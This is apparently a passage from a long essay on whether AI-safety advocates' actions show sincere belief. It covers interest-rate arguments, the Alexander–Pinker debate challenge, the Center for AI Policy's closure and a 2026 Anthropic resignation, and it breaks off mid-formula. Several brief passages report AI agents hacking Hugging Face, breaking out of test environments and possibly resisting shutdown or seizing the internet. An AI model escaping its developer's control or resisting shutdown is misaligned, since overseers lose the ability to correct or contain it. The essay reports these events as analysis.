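Someone who is 90% sure of extinction should borrow as much as they can and stop paying into a pension. But believing the chance is 20% lowers the expected cost of a loan only modestly, and the borrower will probably have to repay all of it, so an ordinary mortgage and pension are consistent with that belief. Advocates who borrow to fund safety research have another reason for caution, because they will have to repay the debt if the research works.

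Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish applied this reasoning to the whole economy in early 2023. If many people expected to die soon, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise. They would do the same if they expected safe AI to make them rich, since there is little point in saving for a time when one will have plenty. A standard growth model puts both effects in one equation:

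$$r = \rho + \delta + \gamma g$$

Here $r$ is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, $\rho$ is people's impatience, $\delta$ is the yearly chance of extinction, $g$ is the growth of consumption per person, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With $\rho$ at 1%, $\gamma$ at 1, growth at 2% and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. Adding a 5% yearly chance of extinction raises it to 8%, while raising growth to 10% without that risk brings it to 11%.

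Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that real interest rates have historically correlated with later growth. With Cotra's probabilities for the arrival of powerful AI, the standard model gave substantially higher rates than the market's. They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of such AI within ten years. Either the markets are right and people should stop forecasting short timelines, or they are wrong and believers can borrow cheaply, for instance to fund AI safety work.

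Believers could also bet on rates directly. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years is worth about $55 when the interest rate is 2% and $23 when it is 5%, so a trader who shorts such bonds before rates rise makes a large profit. Chow and colleagues estimated that if the market were making this kind of mistake, traders could make at least $1 trillion on US government bonds alone. They called their argument the best outside evidence on when powerful AI will arrive, but only one of several models that people should consider.

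Commenters objected that a price reflects only what traders have thought about. If few traders have considered AI, or if those who have control too little money to move the market, we can't infer anything about AI from low interest rates. Even a trader who somehow knew that everybody would die in 2030 would profit from shorting bonds only if other traders came to fear the same thing before then. One commenter said that a professional who made this bet would be embarrassed and fired if it was wrong, and would die without being paid if it was right.

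That objection is strong against using interest rates to rule out sudden extinction. It is weaker if AI brings an economic boom, whether or not catastrophe follows, because traders would be alive to profit when growth pushed rates up. Low rates are therefore better evidence against an imminent boom than against a catastrophe without one. In either case, rates reflect what investors expect, which can be wrong, and are not evidence of whether advocates are sincere.

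### Alexander's challenge to Pinker

On 20 September 2026 Alexander, an AI safety advocate who said he had never debated in public, challenged Steven Pinker on X to a debate "anywhere, anytime". Pinker had long called most scenarios of AI catastrophe preposterous. Alexander also put up money, but Pinker turned the offer down. Pinker later described it as a debate "with money on the line".

Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He argued that formal debates with an audience vote are a spectator sport that forces a complex issue into two sides and rewards clever put-downs, and that the result depends on who buys a ticket. He had taken part in only one, and did not find it edifying even though his side won. He shared Alexander's respect for bets but thought they should be about "verifiable predictions, not audience persuasion".

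Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth and said he had proposed one for a different reason. He considered Pinker's writing on AI dishonourable and wanted to read Pinker's own words back to him on a stage. He then answered Pinker's arguments in writing, starting with his record of predictions. In 2022 Pinker had guessed that larger language models would keep failing at problems such as adding one trophy to two, but GPT-4 solved them. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially. By the time of Alexander's letter, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids.

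Pinker had the stronger argument about the wager. A bet on an audience's vote would have shown how confident Alexander was of beating Pinker on stage, and a skilled speaker can win a debate while being wrong about AI. Alexander's willingness to face a much more experienced opponent does suggest he was sincere, but he said his motive was wounded honour, which he could have felt whatever the true odds of extinction. Pinker's refusal doesn't suggest that he doubted his own views, because his objections would apply to a debate on any subject.

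People usually accept a bet because they like the odds or can easily afford to lose, and they may refuse one because they are short of money, dislike risk or doubt that the other side will pay. Neither choice affects whether the prediction comes true. Alexander's list of Pinker's old forecasts is more informative than the wager would have been, because anyone can compare the forecasts with what happened. But the list bears on Pinker's judgment about how fast AI improves, and someone could be badly wrong about that and still be right that AI will not kill everyone.

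Pinker's condition would allow a better bet. *AI 2027* makes many dated predictions, and Pinker pointed out in November that its most likely year was about six weeks away. He and Alexander could bet money on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027, and both would expect to be alive to pay or collect. To bet on the danger itself, they would need to agree on an event short of extinction that Alexander thinks likely and Pinker does not, such as an AI escaping its developer's control and resisting shutdown.

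## The Center for AI Policy and the dispute over research and advocacy

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small nonprofit that lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws until its money ran out in 2025. Tyler Cowen wanted people who fear AI to write more papers, but Green-Lowe thinks they already write too many. He argues that too many people in the field study the danger and too few ask politicians to do anything about it. This is also a charge of inaction, but it comes from an advocate and is aimed at researchers.

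### What CAIP did in Washington

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. According to CAIP, most of its money came from individual donors, and some early funding came through an organisation that Jaan Tallinn sponsored. It took no money from companies that build AI.

CAIP's most important product was a model law, which Green-Lowe described in a fundraising appeal in May 2025. The law would require developers of the most advanced AI to undergo private audits, and a small new government office could block a model's release if the audit was not good enough. The government could also act at once if an AI system was escaping human control. CAIP did not ask for a pause in AI development. Green-Lowe thought a worldwide pause would probably protect people better, but when he raised the idea with congressional staff he got "blank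 stares and a rapid end to the meeting".

In under two years, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices, ran 20 events and published 14 research papers. It brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate the dangers of AI. It was also the only listed supporter of a bill to spend $5 million on ways for laboratories to check who is buying synthetic DNA, which a terrorist might use to make a weapon designed with AI.

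Most of these figures measure activity. The best evidence of influence is that three congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, including one to give a safety office more power. None of the three bills passed, which Green-Lowe blames on an unusually unproductive Congress. He says naming the offices would break Washington's norms, so outsiders cannot check how much the edits mattered.

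### Why it closed

CAIP had ten staff and needed at least $1.6 million a year, nearly all of it for salaries and health insurance. Its two lobbyists had to cover 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. In May 2025 CAIP had $150,000 left, enough for about a month.

In 2025 Green-Lowe asked Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and several others for money and got none, although a year earlier donors had given six-figure sums after half-hour calls. Scott Alexander and MIRI, which had itself moved from research to campaigning, also turned him down. Green-Lowe says none of them offered a specific criticism. They told him they had more promising uses for the money, that politics no longer seemed an effective route, or that they had heard CAIP was not worth funding.

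The Center for AI Policy stopped most of its work in June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. It estimated that restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

Readers of Green-Lowe's appeal suggested other reasons for the refusals. One, who works in government relations, said press coverage linking safety groups to their rich backers had made federal policy work risky for donors. Another suspected that big funders avoid groups that might slow AI down because the funders own shares in AI companies or are close to people who do. This reader was not confident in this theory and pointed out that Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had funded CAIP anyway.

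CAIP also made mistakes. A former employee has conceded that it hired too quickly, that it put some people in unsuitable jobs, and that two of the founding team left early amid disagreements about direction. Its closure is therefore weak evidence that funders are prejudiced against advocacy, since a funder who wanted many more advocates in Washington could still have turned CAIP down.

### Green-Lowe's argument

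Green-Lowe made his wider case in *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a series of seven posts that began with the appeal for money. He starts by arguing that a company that releases a risky model keeps most of the profit, while the whole world shares any harm. Its managers already know this, so another study of the problem will not change what they do, but a law could.

His next step is that policy research does not spread by itself. He makes an exception for technical safety research, because developers want AI that follows instructions and will adopt a good technique without much persuasion. A rule that costs them money is different. They will fight it, and lawmakers' staff have almost no time to discover its merits on their own. Green-Lowe imagines a staffer who works 3,000 hours a year on six areas of policy, each with 20 topics and 25 proposals per topic:

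$$\frac{3000\ \text{hours}}{6 \times 20 \times 25} = 1\ \text{hour per proposal}$$

Interruptions reduce this hour to 20 or 30 minutes. The inputs are guesses, but they fit what he saw in Congress. In December 2024, he met with at least five offices that were very surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws do not cover AI developers.

He concludes that people should move from research to advocacy. He compares researchers to surveyors, and advocates to the builders they help. A site with 1,000 builders can easily spare one to survey full time, but a crew of two that did the same would hardly build anything. He ranks work by how close it is to changing a developer's incentives. Passing a law comes first, followed by persuading lawmakers, drafting bills, commenting on other people's proposals, and finally general theory. He would turn as many theorists as possible into advocates and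 have the rest write things that advocates could use.

### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe estimated that US AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. He went through organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles and sorted people mainly by job title. He counted a "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate, and divided managers and support staff between the two groups.

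He left out technical alignment staff, government employees, most students, and professors with no explicit tie to a research institute or advocacy group. He also excluded people who recruit or raise money for the field, and anyone who wanted to leave AI entirely to the companies. Finally, he left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, and CAIP's own ten.

The smaller omissions do not change the ratio much. Counting all of CAIP's staff as advocates lowers it to 3.1, and also counting Epoch's staff as researchers raises it to 3.4. Green-Lowe also considered researchers who do some advocacy on the side. If they spend a tenth of their time on it and are half as effective as professional advocates, the original ratio falls to 2.8.

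A bigger weakness is that he often relied on snap judgments and did not publish his list. He said he would consider sharing it, case by case, with people who had a legitimate reason to see it, but most readers cannot check his classifications. The ratio also leaves out technical researchers, so it does not describe AI safety as a whole.

Later estimates do not provide independent support. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), a post by the head of the think tank CeSIA, repeats the figure of 3.6 and credits Green-Lowe's count in a footnote. Michael Dickens cites the same count in a review of the field that the research group Rethink Priorities commissioned. In its summary of the review, Rethink Priorities adds that, according to "quick estimates", putting safety ideas into practice gets less than 10% as much money as research. Dickens writes that he made no serious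 attempt to measure how much work goes into each. He spent three months on the review and has no background in policy.

The claim that researchers greatly outnumber advocates rests mainly on one 2025 headcount by a man who was trying to raise money for advocacy. The claim is probably roughly right, since the gap is large and no one seems to have produced a rival count.

### The case for keeping researchers

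The head of CeSIA would like as many advocates as researchers, or even three times as many. The post's strongest evidence is that of the 97 meetings senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

More meetings would not help if advocates used them to make weak arguments, and a minister who catches a mistake may not agree to another meeting. One Open Philanthropy grantmaker, speaking personally, was very nervous about winning quick victories with weak arguments, and said that some in Congress already doubted the rigour of the case for AI safety. CeSIA's post contains a small example of such an argument. It reported that only one of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI contained the word "takeover". A reader used an AI model to check all the submissions and found that 108 (7%) raised loss of control or something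 similar. The head of CeSIA then added caveats, but maintained that fewer than 1% explicitly discussed extinction or the permanent loss of human power.

Dickens takes the risk of backfiring seriously but thinks people exaggerate it. He found in earlier research that peaceful protests increase public support for a cause, and he infers that quieter advocacy is unlikely to do harm, though he admits he has no direct evidence. He agrees that talking about the importance of AI has encouraged people to build it, and says advocates should stress the danger instead. Stressing the danger may not be enough, since DeepMind's founders met their first big investor through a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, which was already warning about it.

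Advocates also need something sound to propose. Green-Lowe himself says in his history of the field that warnings from Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman and others alarmed Congress in spring 2023, but that the safety movement wasted the opportunity because it had neither a concrete policy nor a political network to promote one. More lobbyists would have fixed only the lack of a network.

Good research also makes advocacy easier. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* gives three examples of influential work that relied on donors. One is the campaign that stopped a moratorium on state AI laws, but the other two are research, namely the *AI 2027* forecast and a graph of the length of tasks AI can complete. The head of CeSIA shows policymakers a paper on misbehaving AI agents in every presentation. Green-Lowe could fairly answer that most policy papers are very different from these. His complaint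 is strongest against papers that don't recommend anything to anyone in particular, and a funder could address that by asking for research that is more useful.

Some of the imbalance also comes from tax law, which limits what funders can support. CAIP was a 501(c)(4), a kind of American nonprofit that can lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. Many foundations cannot give to such groups, and an ordinary charity that supports too much lobbying can lose its tax status.

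Green-Lowe puts more weight on the funders' backgrounds. He reviewed the staff of five large AI safety funders and estimated that they had the equivalent of 19 academic-style researchers and five political experts. He suspects they fund the kind of work they understand. He may be right, but a funder with no political experts also has a legitimate reason to be cautious, because it can't easily judge which lobbyists are good.

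Bad political judgment can do lasting damage. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had the support of only one party, and Donald Trump cancelled it. Green-Lowe thinks advocates were careless to push for the order, and wants them to insist on sponsors from both parties.

### What one more person would add

Even a perfect headcount would not show whether the next hire should be a researcher or an advocate. Suppose there are $A$ advocates, each of whom holds $m$ meetings a year, and that a fraction $p$ of meetings leads a lawmaker to accept an amendment. One more advocate then adds $mp$ amendments a year. One more researcher holds no meetings but raises everyone's success rate by $d$, which adds $Amd$. The researcher is the better hire if

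$$A\,m\,d > m\,p, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \frac{d}{p} > \frac{1}{A}$$

The table assumes a starting success rate of 1% and 100 meetings a year for each advocate. CAIP got three sets of edits accepted from 406 meetings, a rate of 0.7%. With 50 advocates, the new researcher would have to make the advocates' meetings more than 2% more successful.

| Researchers | Advocates | Success rate with one more researcher | Amendments added by the researcher | Amendments added by one more advocate |
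|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 1.03% | 1.5 | 1 |
| 150 | 50 | 1.01% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 30 | 10 | 1.03% | 0.3 | 1 |

Every row has three researchers for each advocate, but the researcher is the better hire only in the first row. The formula does not include the number of researchers, but that number matters indirectly because the 151st researcher will probably find less to improve than the tenth did.

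Green-Lowe counts 56 or so advocates, so another researcher would need to improve all their meetings by about 1.8% to contribute as much as another advocate. A paper of general theory is unlikely to do that, but someone who drafts a bill the advocates lack might do it easily. The calculation supports Green-Lowe's view of theorists but gives no reason to move people who draft laws into advocacy, and he would himself keep perhaps 10% or 20% of the field on drafting.

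The formula treats every amendment as good. Research also helps advocates tell useful laws from harmful ones. If they are promoting a harmful law, extra meetings make things worse.

It also compares two new hires, whereas Green-Lowe wants to retrain people who already have jobs. He says the best advocates are extroverts who enjoy meeting strangers and can quickly tell how those strangers feel, and that few researchers are like this. A researcher who switched to advocacy and succeeded half as often as a professional would add only half an amendment a year. Comparative advantage then favours keeping that person in research, unless the research is worth even less.

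### Campaign money in 2026

A few months after CAIP ran out of money, AI safety groups had tens of millions of dollars to spend on politics. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety rules (WYSU, 2026). By the end of June the group said it had raised $80 million (Axios, 2026), enough to cover CAIP's minimum budget for 50 years. In July it announced $15 million to help a dozen Republican members of Congress (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026).

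The AI industry raised more money. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that the group said in February it had raised more than $125 million. Meta had put another $65 million into two committees that had not yet spent it, according to the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*.

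Safety groups had nevertheless spent more by late June, nearly $28 million against the industry side's $22 million (Fortune, 2026). A large part of both sides' money went on one Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, a candidate who had written a state bill to regulate AI, lost that primary. The two main networks spent $21.3 million for and against him (analysis by The Intercept, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026), enough to have run CAIP for 13 years.

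The industry was more cautious in the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI super PACs changed tactics after a backlash from both parties. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in November (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, which had an obvious interest in saying so, called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but voters had many other reasons for choosing a candidate.

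Election spending does not replace CAIP's work. The head of CeSIA argues that super PACs try to sway the public and rarely reach the 100 to 1,000 officials and advisers who matter most. Smaller groups still try to reach policymakers directly. The AI Policy Institute, which takes its polling to policymakers in both parties, set a base budget of $3.87 million for its charitable work in 2026, more than twice what CAIP needed.

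The new money also brings a problem that CAIP avoided by refusing funds from AI companies. In February, Anthropic was Public First Action's only disclosed donor, so a lawmaker might reasonably wonder whether the group's proposals would benefit Anthropic more than its competitors. Green-Lowe counted advocates before any of this money arrived, and the later estimates reuse his count, so they do not show how many advocates the money has paid for.

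## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had built frontier AI models, resigned from Anthropic and gave up shares in the company to warn people about those models. He posted a warning on X the same day, and it had 169 million views within a week. Critics could not say that he had never built or sacrificed anything, but they attacked him anyway. Some called him too junior to know, some called him a political operative, and others said that warnings like his were advertising for the AI companies.

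### What Coxon did and wrote

Coxon showed an early gift for mathematics at school in Oxford, where he came across Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher", according to the profile *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher* (2026). He spent more than two years at OpenAI and then four months at Anthropic, working on pretraining at both. In this first stage of building a language model, the model learns from a huge amount of text. Pretraining research makes models more capable, not safer, so ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) was wrong to call him a safety researcher.

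In seven posts, Coxon warned that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives who sounded calm in the press expressed fear in private. He thought Anthropic understood the stakes but was racing because it trusted nobody else to act responsibly. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes a later post in which Coxon said that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

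Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of specific misconduct. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His warning included both a report of his colleagues' beliefs and a prediction about what competition would make them do.

### What he gave up and what he kept

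Anthropic's employees receive their first shares after six months, so Coxon left two months too early to get any. He said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". In his essay on whether AI safety is a corporate plot, Scott Alexander thinks the shares were probably worth millions of dollars. Leaving when he did is good evidence of sincerity, because someone who cared mainly about money could have waited until November to post the same warning.

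However, Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI. If governments adopted the ban he suggested, those shares would probably lose value, which makes his warning more credible. But if frightening talk attracts investors, as some critics believe, he could profit from it. Selling the shares or giving them away would have removed this doubt. Daniel Kokotajlo took a more direct risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. As Alexander recounts, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity.

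Coxon may also have wanted attention. He had clearly prepared for some, since the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting him 18 minutes before his first post, but he could hardly have expected as much as he got. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, with a similar message, reached 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 reached about 1 million. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that events earlier in the year had made the public more willing to listen, including the hacking of the website Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. Lambert thinks Coxon was "totally unaware" of what was coming.

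### Hubinger's reply and the calls for a slowdown

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account broadly accurate, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution".

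These replies are strong evidence for Coxon's claim about what people inside the companies believe, but weaker evidence that the belief is true. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and he and Coxon had heard many of the same arguments. Ian Duncan makes a related complaint in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, an essay that Huxiu (2026) translated into Chinese. He accepts that Coxon may be sincere, but objects that evaluators of AI companies and the people they evaluate belong to one circle of 40 or 50 acquaintances. He wants compulsory declarations of interest and outsiders who can repeat the evaluations.

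Hubinger's reply also weakens the sincerity argument. He and Coxon both think AI might kill everyone, yet Coxon quit and Hubinger stayed to work on the problem. Since people with the same belief can make opposite choices, a critic cannot infer much about someone's belief from whether they leave or stay.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" for alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability (quoted in PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). He also warned that large groups of rogue AI agents might be able to seize control of the internet within six months (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*). Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him the same day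 (James, *Elon Musk and Sam Altman Agree With Anthropic Boss*, 2026). Musk had earlier dismissed Coxon's post as a "psy-op", meaning psychological warfare.

The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". paddo points out that they agreed about the danger but not about the remedy. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A critic could say that Amodei had so far given up nothing by agreeing with Coxon.

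More than 20 members of Congress called for action. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Osterhout (2026) reports in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* that Senator Ted Cruz found Coxon's words "scary as hell" but thought a pause impossible because China would not join it. Coxon does not deserve all the credit for these calls, since more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had already endorsed pacing in July. But polling by Blue Rose Research suggested that AI's importance to the public rose more in a week than it had in the past year.

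### Whether Coxon was too junior

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, wrote that he was surprised Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Coxon said it had been four months, and Bremmer did not mention Coxon's years at OpenAI. Someone else called Coxon an entry-level employee.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus corrected both errors in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), although he thinks Coxon's forecast is absurd and so had no obvious motive to defend him. He wrote that some of what Coxon said was true and some speculative, and that the media rarely separate what Coxon was in a position to know from what lay outside his expertise. After about three years at the two companies, Coxon could testify to what people there think, but training language models had not taught him how wars work or how a machine might kill every human being.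 Marcus has never seen anyone who shares Coxon's view address that last question with sophistication.

This is a better version of the competence argument than Bremmer's, because it concerns what Coxon's experience was in. It applies just as much to people who have built AI for 30 years, including the optimists among them, who are no more expert in biological weapons or war than Coxon is.

Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, made the opposite criticism. He called the claim of extinction "absolutely preposterous" and said Coxon had been huffing the fumes inside the AI companies. On this view, working at a frontier developer makes people worse judges of the danger. Hamiel may be right that colleagues can talk each other into a belief. But if outsiders know too little to be trusted and insiders are too influenced by their colleagues, the only people left who could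 give a credible warning are researchers who understand AI but do not work at these companies.

### Whether he was a political operative

Marcus also objected to a thread that portrayed Coxon as a Democratic operative "without real evidence". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Donald Trump, had made a similar accusation in 2025, when he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by rich effective altruists (Fortune, 2025).

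The better evidence concerns publicity. Critics noted the Journal's exclusive and the fact that three AI policy accounts had shared Coxon's thread within 15 minutes. paddo thinks this shows an ordinary press embargo, in which a journalist gets a story early and agrees to hold it until a set time. On 24 September, the publication Pirate Wires claimed that DEY., a public relations firm that represents prominent AI safety advocates, had booked Coxon's interviews, although he had said he was not working with any third party. A forum user copied the post as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026).

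Pirate Wires relied on unnamed sources. If its claim is true, Coxon was not fully candid about who was helping him, which matters because he asks the public to trust his account of private conversations. But that would not make him a party operative or affect what Hubinger and Pachocki said under their own names.

For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and find dozens of accounts that criticised AI safety advocates. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine existed before Coxon resigned, but each became much more common right afterwards.

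Johnston found that much of the activity came from accounts tied to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House. He named the super PAC Leading the Future, its donor Andreessen Horowitz and the *All-In* podcast, among others. But he found that commentators with no known ties to the industry also posted heavily, including a few on the left who dismiss fears about AI as industry hype. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Trump's allies were trying to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism".

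Johnston is not neutral, because he runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticises AI companies. He also discussed OpenAI's subpoena against him on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. His method was one-sided because he investigated who was behind accounts that attacked advocates, but not who was behind accounts that defended Coxon. A sudden rise in posts could mean that the critics coordinated, or only that they all reacted to the same news. Johnston concedes that well-funded groups promote warnings about AI too, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

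Neither side's funding shows whether AI is dangerous. An industry group can be right in its criticism of Coxon, and a public relations firm can arrange interviews for someone who is telling the truth.

### Whether such warnings are advertising

Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", evidently expecting people to say it was. Ioan Marc Jones, a freelance writer, calls such warnings "criti-hype", meaning that technology companies exaggerate a product's danger to make it sound powerful. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), he complains that Coxon and Hubinger offered round numbers but no evidence, and that the public can no longer tell whether to expect a catastrophe or only a share sale. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Jones also suspects that the companies want regulations that would burden their rivals.

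Jones considers rogue AI building biological weapons a serious risk and fears that exaggeration makes people ignore it. However, he claims that none of the industry's earlier warnings, including those about losing control of AI, has come true. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments and into real computer systems that summer. This was some loss of control, though far from a takeover.

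Alexander argues that the marketing theory is false. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Surveys like this may attract people who already think the subject is important, but they show that the fear is common among researchers with no AI company to promote.

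Alexander also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as independent experts. Bengio is a good example, but Hinton began to warn the public only when he left Google.

His argument from dates is stronger. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he joined Karnofsky's conversation with MIRI and discussed the risk that superintelligence could destroy humanity. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate. He can't have invented these fears to sell shares in a company he didn't found until 2021.

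Amodei may have sincerely feared AI since 2013 and also have noticed that talking about this fear attracts investors or favourable laws. However, in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he says that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. That fits Coxon's claim that executives play down their fears in public, and it is hard to reconcile with a long campaign to exaggerate the risks.

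The marketing theory fits Coxon worse than Amodei, because Coxon left without any Anthropic shares and suggested a ban that would hurt sales. But Marcus argues that, whatever anyone's motives, a decade of warnings has made the AI companies richer, since venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever advocates say that AI will kill everyone. He adds that none of the safety work they have paid for has produced a proven solution.

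Alexander's survey and dates don't answer this, because a sincere warning can still attract investors. Marcus is probably right about the early years, as DeepMind's first investment shows. By 2026 investors had many other reasons to invest in AI, and Marcus does not show how much of that investment the warnings attracted.

The campaign group Fight for the Future, in its *Statement* (2026), told the public not to trust "these self-interested billionaires" but to take the danger seriously. It wants Congress to listen to independent experts and to avoid rules that entrench the largest companies or undermine open-source models. Lawmakers and the public can check a bill for those effects without deciding whether Amodei and the other executives are sincere.

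### The demand for proof and a remedy

Emily Forlini, a reporter at Fortune, criticised Coxon for not doing enough with what he knew. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026), she wrote that his posts were vague and more likely to create anxiety than change. He had not published emails or screenshots, pointed to a project that someone could shut down, named leaders who should resign or suggested new laws. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear".

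This resembles the duty argument. Coxon had given up his job and his shares, but critics still accused him of inaction and now wanted documents. They were right that specific evidence would have helped regulators more than a general warning. But he may have had little to publish, since he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety in this way. Forlini also overlooked the temporary ban that Coxon had suggested, although Coxon did not say who would impose it or when it would end.

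### Whether a sincere believer would turn to violence

Other people doubted that anyone at an AI company could believe that AI might kill everyone. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the blogger Sean Goedecke describes their reasoning that if you really believed it, "you'd be bombing datacenters instead of posting on Twitter". This is the same sincerity argument, with violence in place of building or funding. It fails because a sincere believer has good reasons not to be violent.

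Violence is wrong, and believing that a technology is dangerous does not give anyone the right to hurt the people who work on it. Someone who warns about AI to save lives has an obvious reason to reject killing. Many people who feared nuclear war during the Cold War marched, lobbied or wrote letters, and nobody takes their restraint as a sign that they were not afraid.

Violence would not stop AI either. Goedecke observes that nobody can destroy every data centre. Companies in several countries are developing AI, so if one were damaged, the others would carry on, perhaps with less care. Many believers do not want to stop AI permanently. They think humanity can survive in the long run only with the help of superintelligent AI that shares human values, so they want somebody to build it safely.

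Violence would also damage the cause. Advocates need to persuade voters, lawmakers and the staff of AI companies, few of whom would listen to a movement that threatened them. The 1,000 employees who endorsed pacing in July would have been the first victims. Johnston found that opponents were already trying to link AI regulation with extremism, and violence would make that accusation much easier to believe.

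Restraint is therefore almost worthless as evidence of disbelief. Suppose that one sincere believer in 1,000 would turn to violence and that no insincere one would. Learning that a particular advocate has not done so multiplies the odds that they are sincere by

$$\frac{1-0.001}{1-0} = 0.999$$

An estimate of 50% would fall to about 49.97%. The critic's argument works only if most sincere believers would be violent, but most people who hold almost any other alarming belief are not.

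It is fairer to ask for peaceful protest, and there has been little of it. PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning about extinction from AI, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026. A critic might conclude that few people really believe the warnings, but *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers another explanation. It cites a study of 3,467 British adults in which extinction was the AI harm that made people least willing to act. The post also describes a town in Pennsylvania where more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data centre, and the project was dropped.

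## Experiments on whether acting on a warning makes it more credible

Critics who treat inaction as a sign of disbelief often also assume that audiences trust a warning more when the speaker acts on it. Psychologists have tested this assumption in studies of solar panels, home energy use and moral conduct, and found considerable support for it. Nobody seems to have tested it with AI.

### Acts that make sense only to a believer

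In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that people decide what to believe partly by watching what others do. Someone who says a wild mushroom is edible may be lying, but if they eat it, they probably mean what they say, since someone who thought it was poisonous would not risk it. Henrich used the term "credibility-enhancing displays" for such acts, which seem worthwhile to someone who holds the belief but harmful to someone who does not.

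A display need not be a sacrifice, since the person who eats the mushroom gets a meal. Similarly, the trades that Tyler Cowen wants people who fear AI to make are meant to look like a good deal only to someone who expects a crash.

If $B$ means that a speaker holds the belief and $D$ that they make the display, seeing the display multiplies the odds of $B$ by

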